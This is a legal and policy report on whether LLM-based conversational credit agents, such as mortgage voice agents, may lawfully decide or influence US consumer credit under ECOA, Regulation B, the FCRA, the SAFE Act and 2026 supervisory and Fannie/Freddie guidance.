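# Can conversational AI agents lawfully make or influence consumer credit decisions?

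## Background: credit agents and the rules they meet

A credit agent is software that talks with people on a lender's behalf about borrowing money. It may answer a question about interest rates, take down an application over the phone, or work out a new payment date with someone who has fallen behind. Banks have had chatbots and phone menus for years, but most followed scripts. A credit agent runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. The agent can respond to almost anything a borrower says, including things the lender didn't plan for.

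In the United States, two laws from the 1970s govern much of what a credit agent may do. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) controls the use of credit reports and scores. Congress wrote both for lending that relied on loan officers, paper forms and credit bureaus. How they apply to a credit agent depends a good deal on what it does in a given conversation, and agents said to "handle loans" can do very different things.

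### How a credit agent works

An agent needs a language model, instructions, tools and a conversation. The lender or its software supplier provides the instructions, which the model receives before the borrower speaks. They set out which disclosures to read aloud, which subjects to avoid and when to hand the call to a person. The tools are ordinary programs that the model can use. They might fetch an account balance, fetch a credit report or query a decision engine, which is fixed software (a set of rules or a validated score) that gives the same output for the same input. The conversation grows with every turn, and the model bases each reply on the accumulated text.

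Suppose a borrower asks for $18,000 over five years to buy a used car. The model extracts the amount and the term, asks about income and rent, and writes a structured request to the decision engine. The engine returns an approval for $15,000 at 11%, and the model tells the borrower this in speech or writing. The model generates all the text on the lender's side except the engine's answer, and it may reply differently when asked the same question twice.

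One working system of this kind is Betsy, the voice agent of the American online mortgage lender Better.com. ElevenLabs, which supplies the voice software, described Betsy's design in February 2026. One component transcribes the caller's speech, a language model composes the reply, and another component reads it aloud. A single call may trigger dozens of requests to Better's internal systems. A separate loan engine, Tinman, "computes pricing, eligibility, and approvals", and Betsy communicates the results.

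### Deciding, influencing and relaying

An agent makes a credit decision when its own output determines whether a person gets credit, or on what terms. For example, a model makes the decision if it reads an application and three months of bank statements and outputs "decline", and no decision engine or employee determines the outcome.

An agent influences a credit decision when a person or another system makes the decision but the agent affects the outcome, or affects whether the consumer applies at all. It can do this while gathering facts, for example when it judges whether irregular overtime counts as income. It can also recommend one product over another, steer a caller towards a smaller loan, or negotiate within a range the lender has set. Telling a caller that people in their position "usually don't qualify" may be the most powerful influence, because the caller may hang up and never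 apply.

An agent relays when it passes on a determination from elsewhere and adds nothing to it.

These roles attach to particular acts. An agent can relay a rate and later in the same call nudge the borrower towards a longer term, so a lender's assurance that "the engine decides" is only a partial answer. In the car loan above, the agent supplied the engine's input. If the agent recorded take-home pay where the engine expected gross pay, the engine would apply its rules consistently and still compute the wrong answer.

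American bank supervisors have begun to classify these systems in a similar way. On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure, the "transfer of agency" and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.

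That framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight that people often confuse. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), "human-in-the-loop" means a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, while "human-on-the-loop" means a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. An employee watching a dashboard of several hundred simultaneous calls meets at most the second definition.

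### What lenders let agents do in 2026

The best evidence from outside the industry comes from the OCC, whose *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2026* (2026) described banks as taking a measured approach to generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that also take actions). Banks generally confined both to specific uses with human accountability. The uses the OCC had seen were "primarily productivity and customer experience enhancement tools", though it added that banks may consider expanding them to "material financial decisions". By November, the examiners' framework listed credit decisioning among the normal business activities in which a bank might use AI. This helps examiners prepare for such use but doesn't show how many banks have adopted it. The OCC's observations also cover only the banks it supervises, and many American mortgage lenders,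 including Better.com, are not banks.

Among those lenders, the claims are bolder, and most come from companies with something to sell. ElevenLabs reported that Betsy handles nearly 100,000 mortgage calls a month and deals with 35.5% of borrower inquiries from start to finish, saving loan officers more than 1,666 hours monthly. That is about one minute per call, so a large share of the calls are probably short and routine. But the work Better has moved to the agent is not all trivial. It includes routine eligibility checks, conversations about pricing, and rate locks, which hold a borrower's interest rate while the loan goes through. The company says rate locks and credit pulls need the borrower's explicit consent.

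On that description, Betsy relays and influences decisions but does not make them. How much it influences them is harder to tell. Better's chief executive, Vishal Garg, has said the agent can calculate rates across more than 26,000 combinations of product and investor, according to PYMNTS's *Better.com's AI Agent Resolved 35% of Mortgage Calls Alone*. A borrower can't listen to that many quotes, so some part of the system has to pick the two or three to present, and that choice can matter as much as the rate calculations.

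A product from the mortgage software company Tavant comes closer to the line between relaying a credit decision and making one. Its agent, MAYA, can generate a pre-approval letter for a named buyer and a stated amount from a single prompt by a real estate professional, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (July 2026). MAYA relays a decision if a decision engine has already approved the amount, but makes one if the language model itself judges that the buyer's finances suffice. The letter would look the same in both cases. The article also credits Tavant's system with deflecting more than 80% of routine servicing inquiries, which means that those borrowers did not reach a member of staff. The deflection rate is a measure of cost and doesn't show whether the borrowers got correct answers.

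Servicing is the work on a loan after the lender pays out the money, such as collecting payments, answering questions and changing due dates. It suits agents because the volume is high and most requests are alike. FF News' *Loan Servicing Enters the AI Agent Era* (2026) reported in March that the supplier Chaseit.ai was handling thousands of borrower calls a day and expanding towards 30,000, with complex cases going to people. PathPilot, a start-up, offers one agent that collects a borrower's information and checks documents over WhatsApp or web forms, and another that follows up missed payments and negotiates next steps.

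Suppliers differ on how far AI agents should handle hardship arrangements, in which a lender eases the terms for a borrower who cannot keep up with payments. Salient (2026) lists extensions and "hardship evaluations" among the tasks that AI voice agents handle. Lorikeet, which sells support agents to car finance companies, describes a much narrower role. Its agent may apply a standard change of due date that the lender's policy already permits, but it does not invent individual relief or decide that a borrower is in hardship. When a caller mentions a lost job or an illness, the agent should move the case onto a separate hardship path. *How Conversational AI Boosts Collections as Delinquencies Rise*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, describes an approach between the two, in which a chatbot negotiates the amount, date and frequency of payments but offers only options the lender has agreed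 to accept.

These are suppliers' descriptions of what their products do or should do, so they are poor evidence of how many lenders have handed hardship decisions to AI agents. In 2026, agents that relay or influence credit decisions appear to be in use on a large scale, but there is little public evidence of a language model deciding consumer credit by itself.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's trade body, is not pushing for that last step. Wolak (2026), in *MBA white paper urges unified AI framework for mortgage lenders*, reported in June that the association recommends human-in-the-loop oversight, testing and documentation. The association also pointed to uncertainty under two laws outside this report's main subject: the SAFE Act, which requires licences for individuals who originate mortgages, and Regulation Z, which governs the disclosure of credit costs.

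### ECOA, Regulation B and the FCRA

Congress passed ECOA in October 1974, at first to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and widened it in 1976. Its list of prohibited bases, the characteristics on which a lender may not discriminate, now runs as follows:

- race, color, religion or national origin
- sex or marital status
- age, provided that the applicant is old enough to enter a contract
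- income from a public assistance program
- the applicant's good-faith exercise of rights under the Consumer Credit Protection Act, the body of federal law to which ECOA and the FCRA both belong

A paper form can leave these subjects out, but borrowers bring them up in conversation. A caller may explain a gap in her earnings by mentioning maternity leave, or name a disability benefit when the agent asks about income. That information is then part of the text the model uses to produce its replies.

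Regulation B is the federal rule that puts ECOA into practice, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes it. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes protection "in any aspect of a credit transaction", including servicing, collection and changes to existing credit, so the rule applies even to an agent that speaks only to existing customers. It can also cover hardship requests. If a borrower asks for a longer loan term in the way the lender prescribes, the CFPB's commentary treats a refusal as adverse action, the kind of unfavorable outcome that triggers a duty to notify the consumer.

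Discrimination comes in two legal forms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a prohibited basis, as when a lender quotes a borrower a higher rate because she is a woman. Disparate impact means applying a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. Regulation B recognized both until the CFPB removed disparate impact, which the regulation called the "effects test", in a final rule of April 22, 2026.

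ECOA's duties fall on the "creditor". The U.S. Code defines a creditor as any person who regularly extends, renews or continues credit, or who regularly arranges for others to do so. The definition also includes anyone who takes over a loan and takes part in the credit decision. A "person" is a human being or an organization such as a corporation, a partnership or a government body. Software is not on that list, so a credit agent cannot itself be a creditor, and the duties must fall on some company behind it.

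That company need not be the one whose money is at stake. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), defines a creditor as a person who "regularly participates in a credit decision, including setting the terms of the credit". The CFPB's version uses the same words, according to a copy held by the legal database Lexaris in September 2026. For the bans on discrimination and discouragement (putting people off applying on a prohibited basis), the definition also covers those who regularly refer applicants to lenders. A software supplier that only licenses a tool may not be a creditor under either definition. It is much more likely to be one if it runs the agent, tunes how the agent negotiates and so regularly helps to set terms.

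The FCRA, which dates from 1970, governs the companies that compile consumer reports and the lenders that use them. These reports record people's borrowing and payment history, and credit scores are calculated from them. A lender needs a legally permitted purpose to obtain a report, and it must notify the consumer if it turns her down because of what the report contains. The law applies to an agent when one of its tools fetches a credit file. If the agent relies only on what the borrower says and on the lender's own records of her account, the FCRA may have little to do with the conversation, but ECOA still applies in full.

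### Who enforces ECOA, and what a violation costs

Under CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities*, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration enforce ECOA against the institutions assigned to them. The CFPB has its own share of enforcement, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against lenders that the law does not assign to another agency. When the CFPB or one of the banking agencies has reason to believe that a lender has a pattern or practice of unlawfully discouraging or denying applications, it must refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue for damages and a court order to stop the practice.

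States enforce their own credit discrimination laws. The U.S. Code's *§ 1691d. Applicability of other laws* preserves these laws unless they are inconsistent with ECOA, and it bars the CFPB from finding a state law inconsistent if that law gives applicants greater protection. A narrower federal rule therefore does not automatically narrow state law. A borrower whose treatment violates both federal and state law can recover money under only one of them.

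Applicants can also sue, alone or as a class, generally within five years. They can recover their actual losses without a fixed limit, plus costs and reasonable attorney's fees. Punitive damages are capped at $10,000 in an individual case. In a class action the cap is $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less, so it is $500,000 for any lender worth more than $50 million. That looks low for a system that takes 100,000 calls a month, because one bad instruction could affect every caller and the cap would be the same as if it had affected a few hundred. A lender's total exposure can exceed these caps, since actual damages grow with the number of people harmed and the CFPB notes that a violation of ECOA also violates other federal laws.

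Under the U.S. Code, a lender that relied in good faith on an official CFPB rule or interpretation escapes liability under ECOA even if the agency later withdraws it or a court strikes it down. This protection matters more after the changes of 2026. Regulation B also excuses inadvertent errors in some duties, mainly those concerning notices and records, and lists "computer malfunction" as an example. It is far from clear that a language model has malfunctioned when it produces a fluent but false explanation, because it was working in the ordinary way. The excuse does not cover violations of the ban on discrimination.

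### The three views

Lawyers, regulators and lenders disagree about what a credit agent may do. Some hold that present law already allows it any role, including making the decision, because the law regulates lenders and their conduct, and the lender is responsible for whatever the agent does. Others would let the agent explain, collect facts and relay information, but would have a fixed decision engine make every determination. Still others hold that no AI, whether a language model or an older scoring system, should decide alone, and that a person with real authority must take part. This position has more support in European law than in American law. Part of the disagreement is about when a chat becomes a credit decision, since keeping the agent away from decisions achieves little if its casual remarks already count as offers or refusals. The answer also depends on whether an agent can give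 the true reasons for a refusal, and whether unequal effects are still unlawful when nobody intended them. The models also make it harder to meet the legal requirement of equal treatment, because their answers vary from one conversation to the next and can change under pressure from a clever applicant.

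## The view that present law already allows it, with the lender answerable

In American credit law, ECOA and Regulation B restrict how a creditor may treat applicants and require it to explain refusals, but neither requires a human to make the decision. Those who hold this view conclude that a credit agent may take any role, including making the decision itself. They argue that a lender needs no permission to replace a loan officer with a language model, just as it needed none to replace one with a credit score, and that it remains responsible for the model's mistakes.

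Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies on compliance, discussed agentic AI in Mortgage Professional America's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*. In his view, "you should treat it as a human employee". If a lender would be liable for an employee's conduct, it should expect to be liable for the same conduct by an agent, even one bought from a supplier. ECOA requires a reason for a refusal, and Idziak says "You can't just say 'The AI said so.'" He therefore advises lenders to find out what data the supplier trained the system on and how it produces its results.

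Suppose an AI agent tells a caller on maternity leave that the lender will ignore her salary until she returns to work, even though the lender's policy is to count it. A loan officer who said this would expose the lender to a claim of sex discrimination. Under Idziak's standard, the agent's statement would too, and it is no defense that nobody at the company wrote it.

FinRegLab, a research organization that studies technology in lending, shares this view with lawyers who advise lenders. Its *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) treats ECOA and the FCRA as applying fully to machine-learning models that assess borrowers. Lenders that use these models must still give notices that specifically and accurately explain the principal reasons for a denial or a higher rate. The CFPB has withdrawn the circulars in which it applied this duty to complex algorithms, but the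 duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B.

A lender may therefore use an agent for any task as long as the lender can still perform every duty it owes the applicant. If using the agent makes one of those duties impossible, the lender breaks the law. Applicants are also protected only as far as those duties extend. When the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in April 2026, lenders became answerable for less, whatever tools they used.

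### What the bank supervisors changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7 in April 2011, after a financial crisis in which banks had relied on models that underestimated risk. For fifteen years it was the main American guidance on how banks should manage their models. Under it, each model had an owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds.

On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with new guidance, issued as Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC, SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and FIL-15-2026 at the FDIC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves both out of scope. The OCC also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models, which had included an appendix on compliance.

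The agencies' new principles cover only part of a typical lending system. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A score that predicts default fits this definition, but a simple rule, such as a ceiling on the size of a car loan, does not. The guidance also excludes the language model that asks the borrower about her income, because it is generative, even though it is the part of the system whose behavior is hardest to predict.

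It is still subject to supervision. In a footnote, the agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. In another, they kept the power to act when poor management of models results in violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank that departs from it faces no supervisory criticism for that alone. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

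The agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request imposes no rules, but agencies usually issue one before deciding whether to make any. On July 9, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It is unclear whether the agencies have published it since.

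### The OCC's framework of November 2026

On November 4, the OCC filled part of the gap for the banks it supervises with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). This framework sorts AI uses by their consequences and by how much authority the bank hands over. The OCC explains that April's principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI" (super intelligence). The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. The right-hand column below illustrates each for a credit agent and is not the OCC's wording.

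| Pillar | What it covers | A question for a bank with a credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may carry out | May the agent offer a new rate, or only read one out? |
| Risk | The consequences if an output or action is not fit for purpose | Can the bank undo a mistaken refusal? |
| Control | Measures against unauthorized, inappropriate or unsafe actions | Does a person approve a refusal before the applicant hears it? |
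| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Which executive is responsible for the agent's refusals? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Can staff take the calls if the bank shuts the agent down? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Do the records show what the agent told each applicant? |

The OCC does not rule out using AI agents for credit decisions. It advises examiners that uses with higher consequences "may warrant greater restrictions on autonomy", along with more direct human oversight and more independent validation. Refusing a loan would presumably be a high-consequence use, so the OCC favors tighter control over an agent that makes that decision, but it doesn't require a human to make it.

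The OCC holds that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. Morrison Foerster, summarizing the compliance component, noted the agency's warning that the complexity, opacity and speed of these systems may make it harder to "explain an outcome" or detect a violation. The OCC also lists explainability among the factors a bank may use to classify a system's risk. A bank whose agent is hard to explain can therefore expect more scrutiny, and it must still give the applicant the reasons for its decision.

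The framework also covers nondeterminism, a system's tendency to give different outputs for the same input. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its validation work to account for this, and may set monitoring thresholds based on how much variation it expects. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance. A telephone agent that misstated the loan terms in one call out of a thousand would look very accurate on average, but over 100,000 calls a month it would mislead 100 people. The OCC treats variation as something for banks to test and monitor, but a supervisory framework can't determine whether ECOA allows two similar applicants to get different answers.

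None of this binds banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not even expect banks to use the document to assess their own AI. The agency describes its approach as technology-neutral, meaning that it expects banks to conduct their activities safely and lawfully whether their methods are traditional or new. The document may still carry weight in practice, because banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

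### What examiners ask

Examiners had begun asking about AI well before the framework appeared. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report from June, cites three people familiar with the examinations. They said the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks, during routine examinations, to map out how they used AI in higher-risk areas, including lending. One said AI now comes up in every bank examination.

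Many of the examiners' questions concern control. They ask whether the bank has a "kill switch" to shut a system down, and who has the authority to intervene. They ask how the bank holds its suppliers and their subcontractors to its own standards, and whether it could leave a supplier after a safety breach. They also ask whether a tool can reach or infer data beyond its authorized limits. This last question matters for credit agents because an agent with access to a borrower's account might infer her religion from regular donations, even though nobody asked about it.

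These accounts come from anonymous sources because the examinations are confidential, and the sources said supervisors were gathering information rather than restricting particular uses. Still, the accounts fit the view that present law is enough, because the agencies were relying on existing frameworks for models and suppliers and on consumer protection law. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued similarly in September in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026). He wrote that examiners already had some tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even though the recent federal guidance had stopped short of rules.

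An agent may also make a lender easier to hold to account. Many lenders never recorded what their loan officers said on the phone, so a complaint about a call might have rested on the borrower's recollection. An agent can leave a transcript of every call, possibly thousands of them. Idziak told Mortgage Professional America that he would not be surprised if an examiner asked for all the transcripts and used AI to search them for prohibited conduct.

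### Whether guidance without standards leaves lenders guessing

A lender that is answerable for its AI system may not know in advance what will satisfy its supervisor. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion essay on the April guidance, accepts that SR 11-7 suited statistical models but fitted language models badly. It criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework without replacing it, while examiners would still ask banks how they test and monitor these systems. The essay also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being labeled guidance. The April guidance is unenforceable, but this history gives banks some reason to doubt that examiners will treat it that way.

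The Mortgage Bankers Association also stressed in its June white paper that the regulatory treatment of AI is unclear, according to Kingsley (2026), in *MBA calls for unified AI rules in mortgage lending*. The advocacy group Better Markets objected from the borrowers' side that the November framework leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending, according to NJTODAY.NEWS (2026), in *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*.

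The supervisors reply mainly that formal guidance could be out of date soon after it appeared. The sources in the Reuters report said that the technology was moving far faster than the usual cycle of learning and rulemaking. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to revise it regularly. It also wants examiners to take account of each bank's size, complexity and risks, which a fixed list of requirements would make harder. The supervisors do not claim that the present arrangement is final, and Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in the spring of 2026 that the agencies should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future".

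This reply works better for advice on how to test an agent or limit its access to data, which could well go stale within a year. But a lender also needs to know when an agent's remark amounts to a refusal and how specific its reasons for refusing must be, and those answers don't depend on the latest model. The CFPB could provide them in an official interpretation, and a lender that relied on it in good faith would have a defense under ECOA. The OCC's framework offers no such defense, even to a bank that follows it carefully.

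The uncertainty doesn't make credit agents unlawful, but it makes their mistakes expensive. According to the American Banker essay, suppliers' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees, and since January 2026 insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. The lender could end up paying for nearly all of the harm itself. Supporters of the permissive view might see this as how the law should work, since the lender chose the agent and would then have the strongest reason to test it.

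### Whether a mortgage agent needs a licence

The claim that the law regulates lenders and not their tools is weakest in mortgage lending, where the law also regulates the people who deal with borrowers. The SAFE Act of 2008 set up a national licensing and registration system for mortgage loan originators. The statute, as published by GovInfo, defines a loan originator as "an individual who" takes a residential mortgage application and offers or negotiates the terms for compensation or gain. CFPB's *Individuals required to be licensed by states* directs each state to prohibit individuals from doing this work without registering and obtaining a licence. The parallel regulation for bank employees, in the eCFR, also defines an originator as "an individual". The act does not cover car loans, credit cards or ordinary personal loans.

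If "individual" means a human being, an AI agent that negotiates a mortgage is not a loan originator, and the federal rule does not direct states to stop it. Most lawyers who have commented appear to read the rule this way. Finkelstein (2026) reported in *Wither AI*, an article featuring Haydn Richards of the law firm Bradley, that the SAFE Act doesn't require a licence for an AI loan officer, but that other laws and regulators still call for a person to be responsible.

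As a result, an employee who negotiates mortgages without a licence breaks the law, but a program that does the same work does not. Chrisman Commentary (2026), a mortgage trade newsletter, criticised this difference in January. It asked "why should bots be an exception?" when underwriters, who assess applications, may not discuss loan details with borrowers without a licence.

A March issue of Chrisman Commentary (2026) described how regulators distinguish clerical work from origination. Asking for a caller's name and address, and whether they want to buy or refinance, is clerical. Communicating an offer, for example by discussing specific loan programs, requires a licence. By that test, much of what AI mortgage agents now do would require a licence if a person did it. Better.com's Betsy, for instance, discusses pricing.

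Although the wording of the statute supports the lawyers' reading, the newsletter's reading better fits the statute's purpose. Congress wanted the people who negotiate mortgages to meet minimum standards, and a lender could sidestep those standards by replacing its licensed staff with software. Idziak's comparison of the agent to a human employee makes the lender responsible for what the agent tells borrowers. But if a lender treated the agent as an employee in every respect, the agent would need a license, which it could never get. Supporters of the permissive view therefore have to apply the comparison to liability but not to licensing. That position is less simple than the comparison suggests, but it is defensible because the two rules are worded differently.

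How much the gap matters depends on which steps humans still perform. Lenders Compliance Group (2021), a compliance firm, explained that a person can take an application "directly or indirectly", and that someone who negotiates terms can't avoid licensing by having another person receive the form. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who lets an AI agent collect the application and then negotiates the loan herself should need a licence.

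If the roles are reversed, so that an employee takes the application and the agent negotiates, the employee has done only half of what the federal definition requires, and the agent is not an individual. Texas law does cover the employee, because an individual needs a licence for either taking an application or negotiating terms, according to Texas SML's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But the Texas definition also refers to an individual, so it doesn't obviously cover the software.

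The hardest case is a business with no human in either role. *AI-mortgage broker Ralo opens, raises $2.9M of capital* (Finkelstein, 2026) described a new broker that uses AI to automate the entire process and saves borrowers money by cutting out commissioned loan officers, processors and underwriters. Ralo's opening doesn't show that regulators accept a fully automated originator, since a company can keep a licensed person behind the software. But on the literal reading, the SAFE Act covers less of a lender's work when fewer people are involved in it.

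Some suppliers would rather not test the point. Shetty (2026), in *The SAFE Act Line for AI Mortgage Assistants*, wrote that state regulators were starting to ask about AI assistants that take in mortgage inquiries, and that his company keeps its agent short of origination so that no lender has to "sponsor a license for software". The phrase refers to the sponsorship of licensed originators by the companies they work under, as in Texas. The caution is reasonable, although a supplier has an interest in presenting its own product as the cautious choice. If a lender read the statute literally and turned out to be wrong, it would have a problem with every mortgage the agent had negotiated. A lender that hands the borrower to a licensed person before any talk of terms gives up only part of the savings.

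## The view that an agent may talk but a fixed system must decide

A lender that doesn't want to test how far the law lets a language model make credit decisions can leave those decisions to a separate system. The model talks to the borrower, and a decision engine approves or refuses the loan and sets its price. Better.com divides the work this way between Betsy, its conversational agent, and Tinman, its decision engine. The compromise appeals to lenders and their compliance lawyers because lenders have used decision engines for decades and know how to document them.

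### How the split works

When the borrower in the earlier example asks for $18,000 for a used car, the agent enters her answers in a form with fixed fields and reads them back so that she can correct them. Ordinary software checks that each field holds a plausible value, then sends the engine only the form, without the rest of the conversation.

The engine obtains her credit report, applies its rules and approves $15,000, with codes for the reasons it did not approve the full amount. Another program turns those codes into a written notice in wording the lender fixed in advance. The agent reads out the result, but the lender's software does not let it change the amount, the rate or the reasons. If the borrower wants better terms, the agent can only submit a new request or transfer the call.

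Each separation serves a legal duty:

| Separation | Duty it serves |
|---|---|
| The engine receives the form but not the conversation | ECOA's ban on disparate treatment: the engine can't react to a remark about maternity leave |
| The engine alone sets the amount and rate | The same ban: two borrowers with identical entries get identical terms |
| The engine's own codes supply the reasons in the notice | Regulation B's duty to state the principal reasons |
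| The engine obtains and uses the credit report | The FCRA's duty to notify a consumer whom the lender turns down because of a report |
| The agent can't reword the price | Regulation Z: the cost the borrower hears matches the cost in the written disclosures |

The duty to give reasons is probably the best argument for this design. National Mortgage Professional's *The Algorithmic Servicer* (2026) notes that the April 2026 amendments to Regulation B left this duty intact. A rule-based engine can record which rule an applicant failed. A language model asked to explain the same refusal would produce a plausible reason, but it might not be the reason the engine refused the application.

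*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It gave four small open models the details of real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. Each model had to approve or deny each application and choose from nine standard reasons for any denial. The models' reasons matched the lenders' poorly, partly because the details did not include the applicants' credit histories, and credit history was one of the nine reasons. But an agent that tried to explain an engine's refusal from the conversation alone would also lack this information.

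There are few public examples of the full design. FICO's collections chatbot and Lorikeet's agent for car finance companies follow part of it, because the lender sets the permitted options in advance. According to PYMNTS, Tavant's vice president of fintech says agents need permissions like those of employees, along with unalterable logs of every action. An auditor could use such a log to check whether an engine had approved the amount in one of MAYA's pre-approval letters.

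### What Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae require

Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, now both set conditions on the use of AI. Unlike the OCC's November framework, which does not bind banks, these conditions are part of a lender's contract. They also apply to lenders that are not banks.

Freddie Mac acted first. On December 3, 2025, its *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025) told the lenders that sell it mortgages that a "comprehensive governance framework" for developing, deploying and overseeing AI and machine learning would take effect on March 3, 2026. A week later, its *Servicing Updates* (2025) announced the same framework to the companies that service those mortgages. The requirements are in sections 1302.2 and 1302.8 of its guide for sellers and servicers. According to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*,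 companies must show that their processes for managing AI risk are "in place, transparent and implemented effectively".

Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, a law firm's comparison of Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's rules, describes Freddie Mac's as more demanding. Under Freddie Mac's rules, a lender must assess its systems for specific kinds of attack, audit them against named security standards, and monitor them for bias and declining performance. Senior management must approve the lender's AI policies, and the lender must cover any losses its use of AI causes Freddie Mac.

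Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a two-page letter of April 8, took effect on August 6. The April version requires a lender to have written policies on how it develops, uses and maintains AI. A named owner must review the policies at least annually, and they must reflect the law and the lender's own tolerance for risk. The lender must hold its suppliers to standards "no less protective" than these. If Fannie Mae asks, the lender must promptly disclose what types of AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. Fannie Mae updated the letter on October 21, according to its *Servicing Policy Communications*.

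According to National Mortgage Professional, a lender that falls short may have to pay fees or buy back defective loans, and in serious cases it could lose its approval to do business with the two companies. For a lender that depends on selling its mortgages, that loss could be worse than ECOA's capped punitive damages.

Fannie Mae's April letter does not require a fixed decision engine, and neither Cooley nor National Mortgage Professional lists one among Freddie Mac's requirements. Freddie Mac does require a separation of duties, but between the staff who deploy an AI system and the staff who oversee its risks. A lender could therefore let a language model decide and still comply with both frameworks, provided the lender also met its duties under ECOA and other law.

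A lender that limits its agent to conversation must still meet the requirements, because both frameworks cover origination and servicing generally. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* describes them as reaching "nearly every technology-enabled function that touches a mortgage loan". That breadth is sensible, because an agent can change the outcome of an application without access to the engine's rules.

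### Whether the agent really makes no decision

The engine determines every approval and refusal, as defenders of the split say. It is much harder to support the further claim, made by some of them, that the agent therefore has no part in the decision. The engine's log records the form it received and the result it returned, so it is a poor record of what the agent did before or after.

The agent first influences the decision through the questions it asks. Suppose a borrower earns $3,800 a month in salary and $700 from weekend work, and the engine refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments would exceed 40% of income. Her payments would be $1,650. If the agent asks about other income, the engine receives $4,500, computes a ratio of 37% and approves her. If it doesn't ask, the ratio is 43% and the engine refuses her. The log of that refusal would contain a correct calculation and an accurate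 reason code, but nothing to show that the agent hadn't asked about other income.

The agent must also turn ordinary speech into data. A delivery driver might say that he makes "about nine hundred a week, less in winter". Multiplying by 52 and dividing by 12 gives $3,900 a month, while multiplying by four gives $3,600, and an agent that allowed for winter might enter $3,000. The log would contain only the figure the agent chose, not the driver's words or the other possible figures. If a remark about maternity leave led the agent to record a lower income, the remark could affect the decision even though the engine never receives it. Because the agent is nondeterministic, it might also enter different figures for the same sentence on different days.

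The order in which the agent presents products matters because many people will take the first one that sounds affordable. An agent might start with a seven-year loan, which has lower payments but usually costs more in total, and mention the five-year loan only if the borrower asks. Unless the lender designed the system to record every option the agent presented, the log would show the application for the seven-year loan but not whether the borrower had heard of the five-year loan.

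After a refusal, the agent could tell one caller that a request for $14,000 would have a better chance, and tell another only that the decision is final. The first caller's new application would appear in the log, but nothing in it would explain why the second caller never reapplied. If a remark by the agent discourages someone before she applies, the engine has no record of her. Regulation B's ban on discouragement covers some remarks of this kind.

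Bargaining leaves better evidence. A lender might relax the split and let the agent negotiate a rate between 10.5% and 12%. On $15,000 over five years, the higher rate adds about $11 a month, or roughly $675 in total. If the agent returns the agreed rate to the engine, the lender can see from the log who paid more and look for patterns. But it can't tell from the log whether the agent conceded quickly to one borrower and held out against another who made the same request.

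The agent also influences which borrowers reach a person. A caller who says he has lost his job is easy to identify as a hardship case. One who says things have been tight since March may need a follow-up question, and an agent that misses the hint could just offer him a new payment date. The engine's log would show a routine request or nothing. A telephone system might record transfers, but it would not identify the calls the agent should have transferred.

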